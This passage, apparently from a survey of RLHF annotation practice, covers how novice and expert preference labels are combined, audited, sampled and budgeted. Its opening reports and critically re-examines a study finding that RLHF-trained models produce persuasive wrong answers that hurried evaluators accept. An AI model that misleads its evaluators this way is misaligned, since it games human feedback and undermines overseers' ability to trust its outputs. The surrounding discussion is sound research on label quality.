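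Experimental evidence also suggests that people with little time accept convincing mistakes. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave experienced readers and computing students a few minutes to judge answers from models before and after RLHF. The evaluators accepted more of the wrong answers from the models after RLHF. All the evaluators had fixed time limits, so the experiment can't show how much extra time would have helped.

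Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) cast doubt on the training part of this experiment in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. They found that the reward model in the reading task never received the stories the questions were about, and that the policy received extracts so short that 86 to 88% of examples lacked the information needed to answer. Training therefore had little chance of rewarding correct arguments, though it could still reward persuasive ones.

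Chandna and colleagues retested one setting, fixing these problems and switching to a newer model. The model's accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training. They did not repeat the human evaluation. The original study is still useful evidence that capable readers in a hurry can believe persuasive wrong answers, but weak evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches models to write them.

Fatigue and distress might also affect judgements. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, set out how to look for this. They call a lasting change in raters' attention, mood or emotional control a rater state shift. Possible causes include high workloads and repeated exposure to violent or abusive material. If a fraction f of labels comes from affected raters, and the shift changes their probability of choosing a certain kind of answer by δ, then

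observed preference = p₀ + fδ

where p₀ is the preference without the shift. If the shift affects a fifth of labels and changes the probability by 15 percentage points, an even split becomes 53 to 47. Collecting more labels under the same conditions leaves the 3-point error in place, and training can then amplify it.

People who share an employer, schedule and type of content may also change together. With 1,000 raters in groups of 200, one label each and a correlation of 0.1 within groups, the labels carry about as much information as 48 independent ones. The correlation makes the average error harder to detect without increasing it. For an evenly split vote, the standard error rises from 1.6 percentage points to 7.2, so a 3-point shift would be hard to distinguish from random variation.

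These numbers are illustrative. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose a way to measure the effect but did not measure it. They acknowledge that most evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling, and little from preference ranking. They hypothesise that strained raters increasingly favour replies that offer immediate sympathy and unconditional validation.

The proposed pilot would use 200 prompts and three versions of an open model to check whether software can measure this style reliably. It wouldn't test what causes the style. A warm, uncritical style could also come from the developers' own choices or from rested raters who like it. To separate these explanations, researchers would need either individual raters' work histories, which companies rarely publish, or a controlled experiment.

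A data vendor could test for ordinary fatigue much more easily by placing gold pairs at random points in each shift and comparing raters' accuracy in the first and last hours. Random placement would prevent the effect of a difficult batch late in the day from being mistaken for tiredness. Some of the gold pairs would have to require fact-checking, since tired raters can probably still recognise an answer about the wrong subject.

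### When the novice's preference is the data

An expert who disagrees with a novice hasn't necessarily found an error. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles raters can play. Under the extension model, they apply the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to consider. Under the evidence model, they help establish a fact or find out what a community thinks. Under the authority model, they have a right to help decide how the system behaves because they represent the public.

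Each role implies a different rule for expert review. The examples below follow Coyne, and the last column applies the argument to a tiered project.

| Rater's role | Example question | Who may overrule a novice? |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | Should the assistant sound excited or neutral? | The research team, or a senior reviewer who speaks for it |
| Evidence about a fact | Is this medication dose correct? | A specialist with better evidence |
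| Evidence about a community's views | Is it offensive to repeat a word from a popular song? | Nobody, if the rater gave an honest view; a more representative sample can correct the overall result |
| Authority | Should the assistant take a position on a political controversy? | Nobody, if the rater followed the agreed procedure |

Gold labels and high agreement are sensible tests when raters are applying the designers' standards. Agreement can also be informative when raters are establishing a fact. Neither test suits a project meant to find out how people's views differ, such as Meta's Community Alignment. A project also defeats its purpose if it recruits a representative panel and then excludes members who disagree with the designers.

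The role also changes what the 2022 figures mean. OpenAI's researchers said they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they used 75% agreement with their labels as a soft cut-off when selecting raters. A rater who understood the instructions differently was therefore wrong by the project's standard. Anthropic mostly let crowd workers decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. Its 63% agreement rate doesn't imply that the workers were wrong on the other 37% of comparisons, since some of the disagreement may have been about what those words meant.

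Coyne argues that to have authority, novices need to be a random or representative group, not just ordinary people, and that the developer probably has to agree to be bound by their decisions. Contractors whom a vendor hired for their availability and low rates meet neither condition. The developer remains responsible for the result, and describing the contractors' labels as the public's choice would be misleading.

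For factual questions, a specialist should be able to explain what the novices missed. In the warfarin example, the pharmacist can point to the risk of bleeding. If the original raters change their votes after seeing this explanation, their first choice was probably a mistake. If they understand the risk but still prefer the tone of the answer they chose, their preference may be valid, though the pharmacist can still reject that answer as unsafe.

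Coyne recommends separating such questions and using a different process for each. This fits well with scoped tasks, but someone still has to decide how much each result should count. Coyne leaves that decision open and suggests asking which of the three models should govern it. The decision is easy when one answer is dangerous, but much harder when a project has to weigh comfort against a slightly one-sided view of an argument with a friend.

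The emotional support study illustrates the difficulty. A clinically trained rater is better placed than a lay rater to notice that a reply endorses the user's account of events, but the user knows better whether the reply felt comforting. Chi and colleagues suggest that endorsement could reinforce a harmful interpretation, but they analysed the replies rather than their effects on users. Until someone measures those effects, a project has good reason to let specialists label endorsement, but less reason to let them always choose the better reply overall.

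## Choosing which comparisons experts see

After a team decides which questions an expert may settle, it has to choose which comparisons the expert will review. It can use only information available before the review, such as the novices' votes, the subject of the prompt or a model's output. An escalation rule sends comparisons to the expert based on one of these signals, but no single signal identifies every wrong label.

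### Five escalation rules

The simplest rule is to send a pair to the expert when the novices' votes are split. If three raters are each right 80% of the time and err independently, the majority is right on 98.5% of unanimous pairs but only 80% of split ones, so the expert's time goes to the weaker labels. However, the rule misses mistakes that all the novices share, and the expert also gets some pairs that split only because tastes differ.

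A project can also send experts the pairs on which raters report low confidence. Suppose a rater judges 100 pairs, making 8 mistakes on the 20 they are unsure about and 12 on the other 80. Reviewing the unsure pairs would then catch at most 8 of the 20 mistakes. The rater felt sure about the other 12, and an answer that sounds authoritative is likely to make raters feel sure. Raters may also hide their doubts if they think admitting them will count against them.

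Stated confidence can also be a poor guide for AI models. *HyPAC* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) divided labelling between models and people according to how uncertain a model was. On a set of logic puzzles, using a fast model's stated confidence cut the cost of labelling by only 1%, while using the probabilities it had assigned to its own words cut the cost by 44%. Human raters have no such probabilities, but a project can estimate their reliability from past votes, as the Dawid-Skene method does.

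Another option is to escalate by subject or risk, for example by sending experts every question about medicines, however the novices voted. This rule sends up many easy pairs and misses dangerous ones that look harmless, such as a question about salt substitutes that might be filed under cooking. Liu and colleagues report that language models assigned the categories in the Skywork project, and that people who checked 500 pairs accepted the category for 96.2% of them. If the remaining 3.8% is typical of medical questions, about 57 out of 1,500 would be put in the wrong category.

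A reward model can identify labels that don't fit the rest of the data. The project trains it on the novices' labels and sends experts any pair in which the rejected answer gets the higher reward. This works even with one label per pair, but if most raters prefer long answers, the model may flag a careful rater's choice of a short, correct answer.

In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) tested 13 ways of cleaning preference data on four datasets. One method used six public reward models and flagged a label when more than half of them preferred the rejected answer. Removing the flagged pairs produced the policy with the highest average reward of any method on every dataset. Flipping the same labels did worse than no cleaning on three of the four. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, removal raised the average reward from 6.3 to 8.5, while flipping lowered it to 3.2.

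If most of the flagged labels had been wrong, flipping them should have corrected more labels than it made wrong. Many of these pairs were probably close calls or involved trade-offs, which is a good reason to have a person read them. Yeh and Li didn't test human review, and they measured average reward with another reward model, which may score responses much as the committee does.

A model can also pick out pairs on which it has no clear preference, before anyone labels them. In *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal*, Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024) generated eight answers to each prompt and used the policy's own DPO rewards to choose one of the 28 possible pairs. Training on the pairs with the smallest reward gap worked better than training on random pairs, and training on those with the largest gap worked worst. But the labels came from a reward model instead of an expert, and the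 experiment treated them as correct by definition. A human expert would probably make more mistakes on close pairs.

In a random audit, an expert reads a sample of the pairs that the other four rules leave unreviewed. This is an inefficient way to find mistakes, but it is the only rule that can estimate how many the others have missed.

### A batch of 10,000 pairs

Suppose three novices vote on each of 10,000 pairs. An expert who is right 95% of the time decides the split votes, and unanimous labels go straight into the dataset.

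If three novices label each of 10,000 pairs, and each novice is right 80% of the time and errs independently, all three are right on 51.2% of pairs (0.8³) and all three are wrong on 0.8% (0.2³). They disagree on the other 4,800 pairs, which go to the expert, who gets 5% of them (240) wrong. Together with the 80 unanimous mistakes, that leaves 320 wrong labels, compared with 1,040 under a majority vote alone.

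Suppose that 1,000 of the pairs are hard, and novices get only 30% of these right because the worse answer is more polished. To keep the overall average unchanged, they must get 85.6% of the other 9,000 right. On the hard pairs, all three novices choose the wrong answer 343 times (0.7³ × 1,000) and split 630 times. On the other pairs, all three are wrong 27 times and they split about 3,340 times.

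| | Independent errors | With 1,000 hard pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Novices' average accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Agreement between any two novices | 68% | 74% |
| Unanimous pairs | 5,200 | 6,030 |
| Split pairs that go to the expert | 4,800 | 3,970 |
| Unanimous mistakes | 80 | 370 |
| Expert's mistakes | 240 | 200 |
| Total wrong labels | 320 | 570 |
| Wrong labels with majority vote alone | 1,040 | 1,290 |

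The second batch contains almost 80% more wrong labels than the first, even though it looks better by the usual measures. Agreement is higher, Cohen's kappa rises from 0.36 to 0.47 (if A and B are equally common), and the expert has 17% less to read.

The mistakes are also concentrated in the hard pairs, which account for about 375 of the 570. More than a third of the hard pairs have the wrong label, compared with about 2% of the rest. A better expert would help only a little, because even one who never made a mistake would leave the 370 unanimous errors in place.

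### Auditing unanimous votes

Suppose the expert also looks for such errors by labeling 500 random unanimous pairs without seeing the novices' choices. The expected number of disagreements with the novices is 32 in the batch with independent errors and 53 in the batch with hard pairs.

Many of these disagreements are the expert's own mistakes: about 25 in the first batch and 23 in the second. If e is the share of unanimous labels that are wrong, and the expert errs 5% of the time on both right and wrong labels, then

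disagreement rate = 0.95e + 0.05(1 − e) = 0.05 + 0.90e

With 53 disagreements in 500 pairs, e is about 6%. The plausible range is wide, roughly 3% to 9%, or 190 to 550 mistakes among the 6,030 unanimous pairs, but the estimate is still precise enough to show that the project has a problem.

The audit itself corrects very little. The sample contains about 31 of the 370 unanimous mistakes. Replacing every novice label in the sample with the expert's would fix 29 of these but introduce 23 new mistakes. In the batch with independent errors, doing so would make the sample worse, because three agreeing novices are more reliable than one expert. A second expert should therefore check the disagreements before anyone changes a label.

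The audit is more useful for finding what the mistakes have in common. If most of the confirmed mistakes concern medicines, the project can send every medical question to the expert. Suppose there are 1,500 medical pairs, including all 1,000 hard pairs. The expert would read about 685 more pairs, and the total number of wrong labels would fall from 570 to about 260.

Software can also search for pairs that resemble a known mistake. Liu and colleagues tested their reward model on human-verified pairs and, for each one it got wrong, retrieved up to eight similar pairs from the unchecked data. For each one it got right, they retrieved 8 × (1 − p) similar pairs, rounded up, where p was the probability the model gave the correct answer. They therefore retrieved four pairs when the model chose correctly with 60% confidence, and one pair when its confidence was 90%.

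Language models then labelled the retrieved pairs, using similar human-labelled pairs as examples. In a separate check on human-verified pairs, this procedure matched 93% of the labels on objective questions and 84% on subjective ones. A tiered project could use the same search to choose what its experts read next, starting with mistakes from the audit.

Zeng and colleagues use a random sample to decide how much to escalate. Their method, HyPAC, gives easy items to a fast AI model, harder ones to a slower reasoning model, and the most uncertain ones to people. Two uncertainty thresholds separate the groups. For each possible pair of thresholds, the method estimates the overall error rate from a sample with known labels and calculates an upper limit:

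upper limit = estimated error rate + 1.645 × s / √m

Here s is the standard deviation of the errors in the sample, m is the sample size, and 1.645 corresponds to 95% confidence. HyPAC then picks the least expensive thresholds whose upper limit is below the project's maximum acceptable error rate.

A project could use the same formula to decide whether to accept unanimous novice votes. Suppose it tolerates an error rate of up to 5%, and a reviewer who makes no mistakes checks 500 of these votes. If 8 are wrong, the upper limit on the error rate is 2.5% and the project can accept the rest. If 31 are wrong, the upper limit is 8.0% and the project has to escalate more pairs.

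On MATH-500, a set of maths problems, HyPAC cut costs by 78.5% with an average error of 4%. This saving excludes the cost of the labels needed to set the thresholds. It also depends on an artificial cost for human work, set equal to that of the longest answer the models could write. The guarantee holds only if new items resemble the sample and the human labels are correct, which is rarely true of labels in preference data.

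### What a correct label costs

At the rates in the earlier cost example, an expert review costs $25 and each novice vote about $1.67. For the same 10,000 pairs, the options compare as follows:

| Plan | Cost, independent errors | Wrong labels | Cost, with hard pairs | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three novices, majority vote | $50,000 | 1,040 | $50,000 | 1,290 |
| Two novices, expert decides disagreements | $113,000 | 560 | $99,000 | 810 |
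| Three novices, expert decides split votes | $170,000 | 320 | $149,000 | 570 |
| Same, plus the audit and all medical questions | – | – | $179,000 | 260 |
| One expert labels everything | $250,000 | 500 | $250,000 | 500 |

With independent errors, having three novices label each pair and sending split votes to an expert costs $17 per pair instead of $25 and produces fewer mistakes than the expert alone. With hard pairs, this plan is even cheaper, but the expert alone would do slightly better. The comparison depends on the expert's accuracy. An expert who was right 99% of the time would make only 100 mistakes labelling every pair, while the split-vote rule would still leave about 410.

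Sending the medical questions to the expert is the best value in the table. It costs about $17,000 and prevents about 310 mistakes, or $55 per mistake, compared with about $137 per mistake for sending split votes. But the project could not have chosen the right category without evidence, which is a good reason to pay $12,500 for the audit.

Novice labels can also cost more than their advertised price. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), raters judged whether "they" referred to one person or several. Crowd workers cost $40.98 per 100 examples, but the researchers had to pay everyone and kept only some of the workers' labels, which raised the cost to $93.33 per 100 usable examples. Local students cost $68.75 and were more accurate than the crowd workers who described themselves as experts in English.

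If discarded work raised the price of novice votes by the same factor in the 10,000-pair example, three votes would cost $11.39 instead of $5. If errors were independent, the tiered plan would then cost about $234,000 and would lose most of its saving.

### Letting an AI model label first

An AI model can replace the novices altogether, but whether it is much cheaper than crowd workers depends on the model. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) compares prices for labelling the opinions in a text. Three crowd workers cost about £0.41 per example. A model run on the researchers' own hardware would cost at most $0.0025, and GPT-5.2 Pro, an expensive commercial model, would cost about $0.36.

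Having more labels can also matter more than selecting items carefully. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* tested four automated rules for choosing which TikTok items people should label, and none was consistently better than choosing at random. Most of the classifiers performed worse when trained on 530 human labels, which cost $44, than on about 25,000 AI labels, which cost $29. However, these rules chose items for their value as training data, so they may not be a good guide to how well escalation rules find mistakes.

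#### RLTHF

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, combined AI labels with a small number of human ones. Their method, whose name stands for reinforcement learning from targeted human feedback, works in rounds:

1. GPT-4o labels every pair.
2. The researchers train a reward model on these labels and calculate the reward gap between the chosen and rejected answers in each pair.
3. Software sorts the pairs by this gap. It trusts the labels at the top, where the reward model strongly agrees with GPT-4o, and flips the labels at the very bottom without anyone reading them.
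4. People label the doubtful pairs next to the flipped ones.
5. The researchers train a new reward model on the human labels and the more trustworthy AI labels. They repeat each human label several times so that it carries more weight, and then start the next round.

The team ran this process on a quarter of each dataset and used the final reward model to label the rest. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, accuracy rose from 74.7% with GPT-4o alone to 89.6% with human labels for 6% of the dataset, or about 9,700 pairs. On summaries of Reddit posts, it rose from 78.8% to 88.0% with human labels for 7%, or about 6,500 pairs. Xu and colleagues say this matches full human annotation with 6–7% of the effort.

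The main weakness is the standard of comparison. Xu and colleagues started with existing human labels, which contain many mistakes. To correct them, they trained a reward model on the full set, flipped the labels that differed from its predictions (25% of the Anthropic data and 20% of the summary data), and treated the result as the truth.

This standard favors the method because it consists of labels that a reward model could already predict easily. An accuracy of 89.6% therefore doesn't mean RLTHF matched 89.6% of people's actual choices. Producing the standard also required all the human labels the method is supposed to avoid.

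To support flipping the labels, Xu and colleagues trained models with DPO on the original and flipped versions and compared their answers with those of the model before DPO. A separate AI judge preferred the DPO model's answers 55.7% of the time with the flipped Anthropic labels and 51.0% with the originals, so flipping probably made that dataset better for training. For the summaries, the figures were 60.2% with flipped labels and 59.4% with the originals, a difference small enough to be chance.

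Models trained on RLTHF's labels did slightly better than those trained on the full set of flipped labels, with win rates of 58.1% and 62.3%. With the same number of human labels on random pairs, the win rates were only 52.5% and 59.8%. This is fairly good evidence that choosing the pairs helps, but much weaker evidence that a real project could cut its human labelling by 94%.

The human labels also needed extra weight. In a test on the Anthropic data with the smaller GPT-4o mini, five rounds raised accuracy from 75.0% to 87.7%. When the team neither repeated the human labels nor left out doubtful AI labels, accuracy reached only 75.8%, hardly better than with no human labels. A tiered project could similarly waste its experts' corrections if it mixes them into a much larger set of novice labels without giving them extra weight.

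Flipping labels without checking them would be risky in a specialist field. Suppose GPT-4o correctly labels the short warfarin answer as better, but its other labels have trained the reward model to favor long answers. The correct label could then fall to the bottom of the ranking, where software would reverse it. In RLTHF, people also check a few labels from the top of the ranking, but these labels make up less than 0.1% of the data. That is enough to reveal that the AI has misunderstood the task, but not to find a rare mistake that it makes consistently.

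#### Hybrid Preferences

RLTHF looks for labels that are likely to be wrong. *Hybrid preferences* (Miranda, 2024) describes a method from the Allen Institute for AI that instead predicts which pairs will improve a reward model if a person labels them.

The team started with MultiPref, whose pairs have both human and GPT-4 labels. It created many mixtures of these labels and trained a reward model on each. For every mixture, it counted how many of the pairs using human labels had certain features, such as a long prompt or two similar answers. The team then fitted a quadratic regression to predict the reward model's score on RewardBench from these counts. It could use the regression to compare new mixtures without training more reward models, and choose the mixture with the highest predicted score.

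The best mixture of human and AI labels, with human labels for about 37% of MultiPref, outperformed the fully human-labelled dataset on RewardBench. Human labels were most useful for prompts with a moderate level of safety concern or complexity. Miranda suggests that simple pairs may not need human labels and that the most complex ones may be at least as hard for people as for the AI.

MultiPref includes labels from crowd workers, so its results may not apply to specialists. A pharmacist's opinion may help a lot on a pair where a novice's adds nothing. A tiered project could use the same method to send simple pairs to an AI model, moderate ones to novices and complex ones to experts, but it would first need labels from all three on the same pairs.

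The method also depends on RewardBench being a good target. Liu and colleagues found that raising a reward model's RewardBench score from about 80 to above 90 did not consistently improve its results on seven newer benchmarks. A mixture chosen to maximize this score could leave out human labels that matter elsewhere.

### Dividing a budget between kinds of label

A project that uses several kinds of label has to decide how many of each to buy. Liu and colleagues suggest planning with the formula

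B ≈ c_H · N_H + c_1 · N_1 + c_2 · N_2

where B is the budget, each c is the cost of a label and each N is the number of pairs. The three terms stand for human labels, AI labels guided by human examples, and automatic checks by reward models. Guided AI labels often cost a tenth or a hundredth as much as full human ones.

Their annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, or roughly 80,000 to 120,000 in total. At an estimated $0.10 to $0.70 each, the human work cost somewhere between $8,000 and $80,000. In a test of the first round, human checking improved the reward model's average score by 2.3 points, while unguided AI checking improved it by only 0.1. A small set of human labels can therefore be worth its higher price, though newer AI models might narrow the gap.

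Dong, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Labels or Preferences?*, analyse a related choice mathematically. Two AI models estimate a quantity, such as how polite a message is. The project can pay for the true value or pay less for a judgement of which estimate is closer. If the cheap comparison costs 1 and the true value costs ρ, the budget is

ρ · n_true + n_comparison ≤ B

Dong and colleagues prove that comparisons can't fully replace true values. When the true values contain information that the comparisons lack, the uncertainty of the final estimate grows without limit as the share of true values approaches zero. Comparisons are worth buying when ρ is greater than the ratio of the information in a true value to that in a comparison. For example, if a true value is four times as informative as a comparison, the project should buy some comparisons whenever a true value costs more than four times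 as much.

Dong and colleagues assume that the cheap comparisons are always correct, and in their test on online requests, they calculated those comparisons from the true scores. Novices who share mistakes provide less information, which weakens the case for buying many votes, even though an expert review costs 15 times as much as a novice vote in the 10,000-pair example. The theory also concerns estimating a statistic, such as the link between politeness and cautious wording, not training a reward model.

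Instead of reviewing comparisons, experts can write model answers for the policy to imitate. *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs* (Wang, Verma and colleagues, 2026) tested different splits of up to 15,000 examples between model answers and data for reinforcement learning or DPO. For most tasks, 55% to 75% of the possible range of splits came within 10% of the best result. This near-optimal range generally widened when model answers cost up to ten times as much as comparisons.

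A project therefore probably doesn't need the perfect division, although a 10% tolerance is generous. If the best policy solves 80% of maths problems, one that solves 72% still counts as close. Wang and colleagues recommend testing five divisions on a small model and choosing the middle of the range that works well. With a 5% tolerance, this gave an acceptable division for the larger model in 94% of their tests.

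In Yang and colleagues' simulated experiments, it was better to spend more of the labelling budget in early rounds of training than in later ones. In a tiered project, early expert reviews also reveal unclear instructions before novices have labelled thousands of pairs.

Expert labels can also improve an AI first tier. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) compares two ways to use a small set of true labels when a project has several AI judges. Calibrating all the judges, so that their stated confidence matched how often they were right, usually worked better than keeping only the most accurate ones. Calibrated confidence also makes it easier to set a sensible threshold for escalation.

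*Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget* (2026) is about dividing a budget among AI judges that differ in price and reliability. It builds on statistician Jerzy Neyman's 1934 rule of taking more samples from groups whose results vary more. The method measures how much each judge's scores vary as it collects them, and it produced more accurate estimates than dividing the budget equally.

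Neyman's original rule can also help plan an expert audit. Suppose 2% of unanimous labels are wrong on general questions and 20% are wrong on medical ones. The standard deviations are 0.14 and 0.40, so the expert should check medical pairs at nearly three times the rate of the others to estimate the overall error rate as precisely as possible. The project team won't know these error rates at the start, but can get a first estimate from a small random audit.

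## Expert final review and its own errors

In "final review", an expert may relabel every item, decide only the items on which novices disagree, or check a sample and then accept or reject the whole batch. These procedures provide very different guarantees.

When an expert relabels every item, the expert's mistakes replace the novices'. If the expert is right 95% of the time, about 5% of the final labels are wrong, however accurate the novices were. An expert who decides only disputed items is just as accurate on those items but leaves the others unchecked. In the 10,000-pair batch with hard pairs, this left 370 pairs that the novices had unanimously mislabeled. Checking a sample corrects only the labels in that sample, but it can limit how often a bad batch is accepted.

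### What a sample can guarantee

That limit depends on the size of the sample, which most projects choose without any statistical reason, according to Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024), in *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation*. They recommend acceptance sampling, which the US military first used to judge deliveries of equipment. The project picks a sample size n and the largest number of mistakes, c, that it will tolerate in the sample. With X for the number of mistakes the reviewer finds, the plan has to satisfy two conditions:

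P(X ≤ c) ≥ 1 − α if a share p_a of the batch is wrong

P(X ≤ c) ≤ β if a share p_r of the batch is wrong

Here p_a is an error rate the project is happy to accept, and p_r is a higher one that it wants to reject. α is the risk of rejecting a good batch and β the risk of accepting a bad one. Because the reviewer never draws the same label twice, the probabilities come from the hypergeometric distribution:

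P(X = k) = C(K, k) · C(N − K, n − k) / C(N, n)

where N is the number of labels in the batch and K the number that are wrong.

BeaverTails used a rule of this type, with a sample of at least 10% and a minimum of 90% agreement. Suppose a batch of 200 labels contains 30 wrong ones, or 15%. The reviewer checks 20 labels and accepts the batch if no more than 2 are wrong. The chance of finding none is 3.2%, of finding one 12.9%, and of finding two 23.3%, so this bad batch passes 39% of the time. In a batch of 1,000, the same rule means checking 100 labels and allowing 10 mistakes, which works much better:

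| Share of labels that are wrong | Chance that a batch of 200 passes | Chance that a batch of 1,000 passes |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 93% | 99% |
| 8% | 80% | 84% |
| 15% | 39% | 9% |

Under this rule, the reviewer also rejects some batches that meet the 90% standard, including about one in five or six of those with 8% wrong labels.

The number of labels in the sample matters far more than the percentage. If the reviewer checks 60 labels from a batch of 200 and accepts up to five mistakes, a batch with 15% wrong passes 6% of the time, and one with 5% wrong fails 4% of the time. With the same 60 checks in a batch of 1,000, those rates rise to 9% and 7%. A fixed percentage therefore checks too few labels in small batches, and small weekly deliveries are common in this work.

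Accepting a batch does not correct the labels outside the sample. When the batch of 200 with 30 mistakes passes, the reviewer has found at most two of them, so at least 28 of the 180 unchecked labels (slightly more than 15%) are wrong. A vendor could also return a rejected batch unchanged. If the reviewer draws a new sample each time, the batch has a 78% chance of passing within three attempts, so the project team should require evidence of relabelling before reviewing it again.

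A sample also measures only the batch's average error rate. Suppose a batch of 1,000 questions includes 20 about medicines, and those 20 are the only ones labeled incorrectly. The batch will almost certainly pass, since only 2% of its labels are wrong. Sampling the medical questions separately would expose the problem.

Klie and colleagues show that reviewers can often stop early. They simulated checks on CoNLL-2003, a set of 3,380 sentences in which people had labelled names. Of these sentences, 6.4% contain an error. With error thresholds of 2% and 5%, a fixed sample required 278 sentences, while checking one sentence at a time and stopping once the result was clear took about 98 on average. The saving was smaller for a set of film reviews whose error rate of 2% lay between thresholds of 1% and 3%, where the number checked fell from 682 to an average of 462.

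Estimating a batch's error rate usually takes more work than deciding whether to accept the batch. Klie and colleagues calculate that if 10% of a batch of 1,000 is wrong, a sample of 100 gives an estimate with a margin of error of plus or minus 5.5 percentage points. An error rate of 10% reported from such a sample could therefore describe anything from a very good batch to a poor one.

### How a visible label influences the reviewer

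These calculations all assume that the reviewer recognises every mistake. Reviewers are least likely to do so when they see the existing label first, because people tend to rely on the first answer they see, which psychologists call anchoring.

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, studied how 2,784 crowd workers checked labels that they believed came from an AI system. Each worker saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a suggested figure for a given year and category, and the worker decided whether the figure was correct. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves to control the mistakes in them.

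They randomly varied whether the first three suggestions were all correct or all wrong, whether workers who rejected a suggestion had to enter the correct figure, and whether the most accurate 10% of workers would earn a £0.75 bonus. They then scored each worker on the other seven tables, four of which had wrong suggestions.

Workers judged 66% of these suggestions correctly when they didn't have to enter the right figure and 68% when they did. Neither score is much better than the 57% they would have gotten by rejecting every suggestion.

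The reviewers caught 82% of misspelt or invented figures and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of suggestions that broke the task's definitions, even though those definitions appeared at the bottom of every screen. Each percentage rests on very few examples because there were so few tables, but the gap is large. Similarly, a reviewer of preference pairs might notice that an answer stops mid-sentence but overlook a dangerous drug interaction.

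Workers who had to supply the correct figure rejected fewer suggestions, both right and wrong. They missed more mistakes but also changed fewer correct labels, and a fuller statistical analysis found no clear change in overall accuracy. Many review tools also make rejecting a label more work than approving it, because an expert can approve with one click but must write a reason to overturn. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the labels and another correct them. A project with few experts could instead ask for a short reason for both approvals and rejections.

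Neither the bonus nor the first three suggestions had a clear effect, but workers' attitudes did. Those who had expressed more scepticism about AI in an earlier survey missed fewer mistakes and were more accurate, even though they also rejected more correct suggestions. A senior reviewer who trusts a particular vendor or rater may similarly miss more of their mistakes, though the experiment did not test that.

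The participants were not experts, and an expert would probably know the definitions. The experiment shows how people fail when they check a visible label, but it had no group that worked without suggestions, so it can't show how much better people would have done without the label.

#### Blind relabelling or visible review

In blind relabelling, the expert sees the prompt and the answers but not the novices' label, and software compares the two labels afterwards. A simple model shows when this is worth doing. Suppose the expert accepts the visible label without really judging it on a fraction a of items, and otherwise judges with accuracy e. If a share q of the existing labels is right, the accuracy after visible review is

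a · q + (1 − a) · e

Blind relabelling leaves an error rate of e, the expert's own error rate. Visible review therefore leaves more errors than blind relabelling when the existing labels are less accurate than the expert, and fewer when they are more accurate. For example, an expert might be 95% accurate but accept 30% of labels unexamined. In a batch of 1,000 labels with 15% wrong, visible review leaves 80 mistakes and blind relabelling leaves 50. If only 3% of the labels are wrong, visible review leaves 44 mistakes and blind relabelling still leaves 50.

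This supports blind review for disputed and high-risk items, where novices are weakest. On routine items where several votes agree, showing the expert the label does less harm and saves time, which is why Cheems used visible review.

For acceptance sampling, the choice matters even more. The next table applies the rule for batches of 1,000, which allows ten disagreements in 100 checks:

| Share of labels that are wrong | Reviewer who makes no mistakes | Blind reviewer, 95% accurate | Same reviewer with visible labels |
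|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99% pass | 65% pass | 93% pass |
| 15% | 9% pass | 1% pass | 23% pass |

The blind reviewer rejects a third of the good batches because the reviewer's own mistakes count as novice errors, as in the audit of unanimous votes. The reviewer who sees the novices' labels rarely rejects good batches but accepts nearly a quarter of the bad ones. A team that switches to blind review without changing its rejection threshold will wrongly conclude that quality has dropped sharply.

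#### Fatigue and the incentive to approve

Tired reviewers probably rely more on the label they are shown. In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) interviewed ten researchers who had worked on labelling projects. The interviewees tended to describe errors as honest mistakes caused by fatigue and by shortcuts such as judging a text's tone from keywords. Ten interviews are too few to show how common these errors are, and the task that Beck and colleagues set was too short to reveal the effects of fatigue.

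Quick approval can also pay better than careful review. If a vendor pays a specialist $25 per reviewed pair, careful work at ten minutes per pair earns $150 an hour. A specialist who approves each pair after two minutes earns $750 an hour, and nobody will notice unless someone checks the reviews. Specialists may also feel social pressure to approve, since each rejected batch can delay a delivery and start an argument with the vendor. Paying by the hour removes the financial incentive to rush but not the social pressure.

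### Measuring the reviewers

Many projects track the overturn rate, the share of labels that a reviewer changes. This number is ambiguous on its own, because a low rate may mean that the labels are good or that the reviewer is approving them without checking carefully.

Planted errors resolve the ambiguity. The project mixes labels it knows to be wrong into the review queue, along with some it knows to be right. If the reviewer overturns a share d of the planted wrong labels and a share f of the planted right ones, the true share of wrong labels in the ordinary work, w, follows from the overall overturn rate, o:

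w = (o − f) / (d − f)

Suppose two reviewers each overturn 13% of the labels in their queues. The first catches 95% of planted errors and wrongly overturns 5% of good labels, so about 9% of the labels in that queue were wrong before review. The second catches 66.5% and wrongly overturns 3.5%, so about 15% of the labels in that queue were wrong, and the reviewer missed about a third of them.

These estimates need a fair number of planted errors. With 50, a catch rate of 66.5% has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. Like gold items for novices, planted errors must include some that are hard to spot.

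Second reviewers reduce mistakes more directly. If two experts who are each right 95% of the time label every pair independently and a third settles their disagreements, 99.3% of the final labels are right. However, the project pays for more than two expert reviews per pair. Sending a second expert only the labels that the first expert changed, and keeping a change only if both agree, costs much less.

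In a batch with 15% wrong labels, one expert reviewing blind would overturn 18.5% of the labels, and nearly a quarter of those changes would be mistakes. Having a second expert review the overturned labels would cut the final share of wrong labels from 5% to 1.7%. At $25 a review, this would raise the cost per pair from $25 to about $30. Both calculations assume that the experts err independently, which may not be true of specialists trained in the same tradition.

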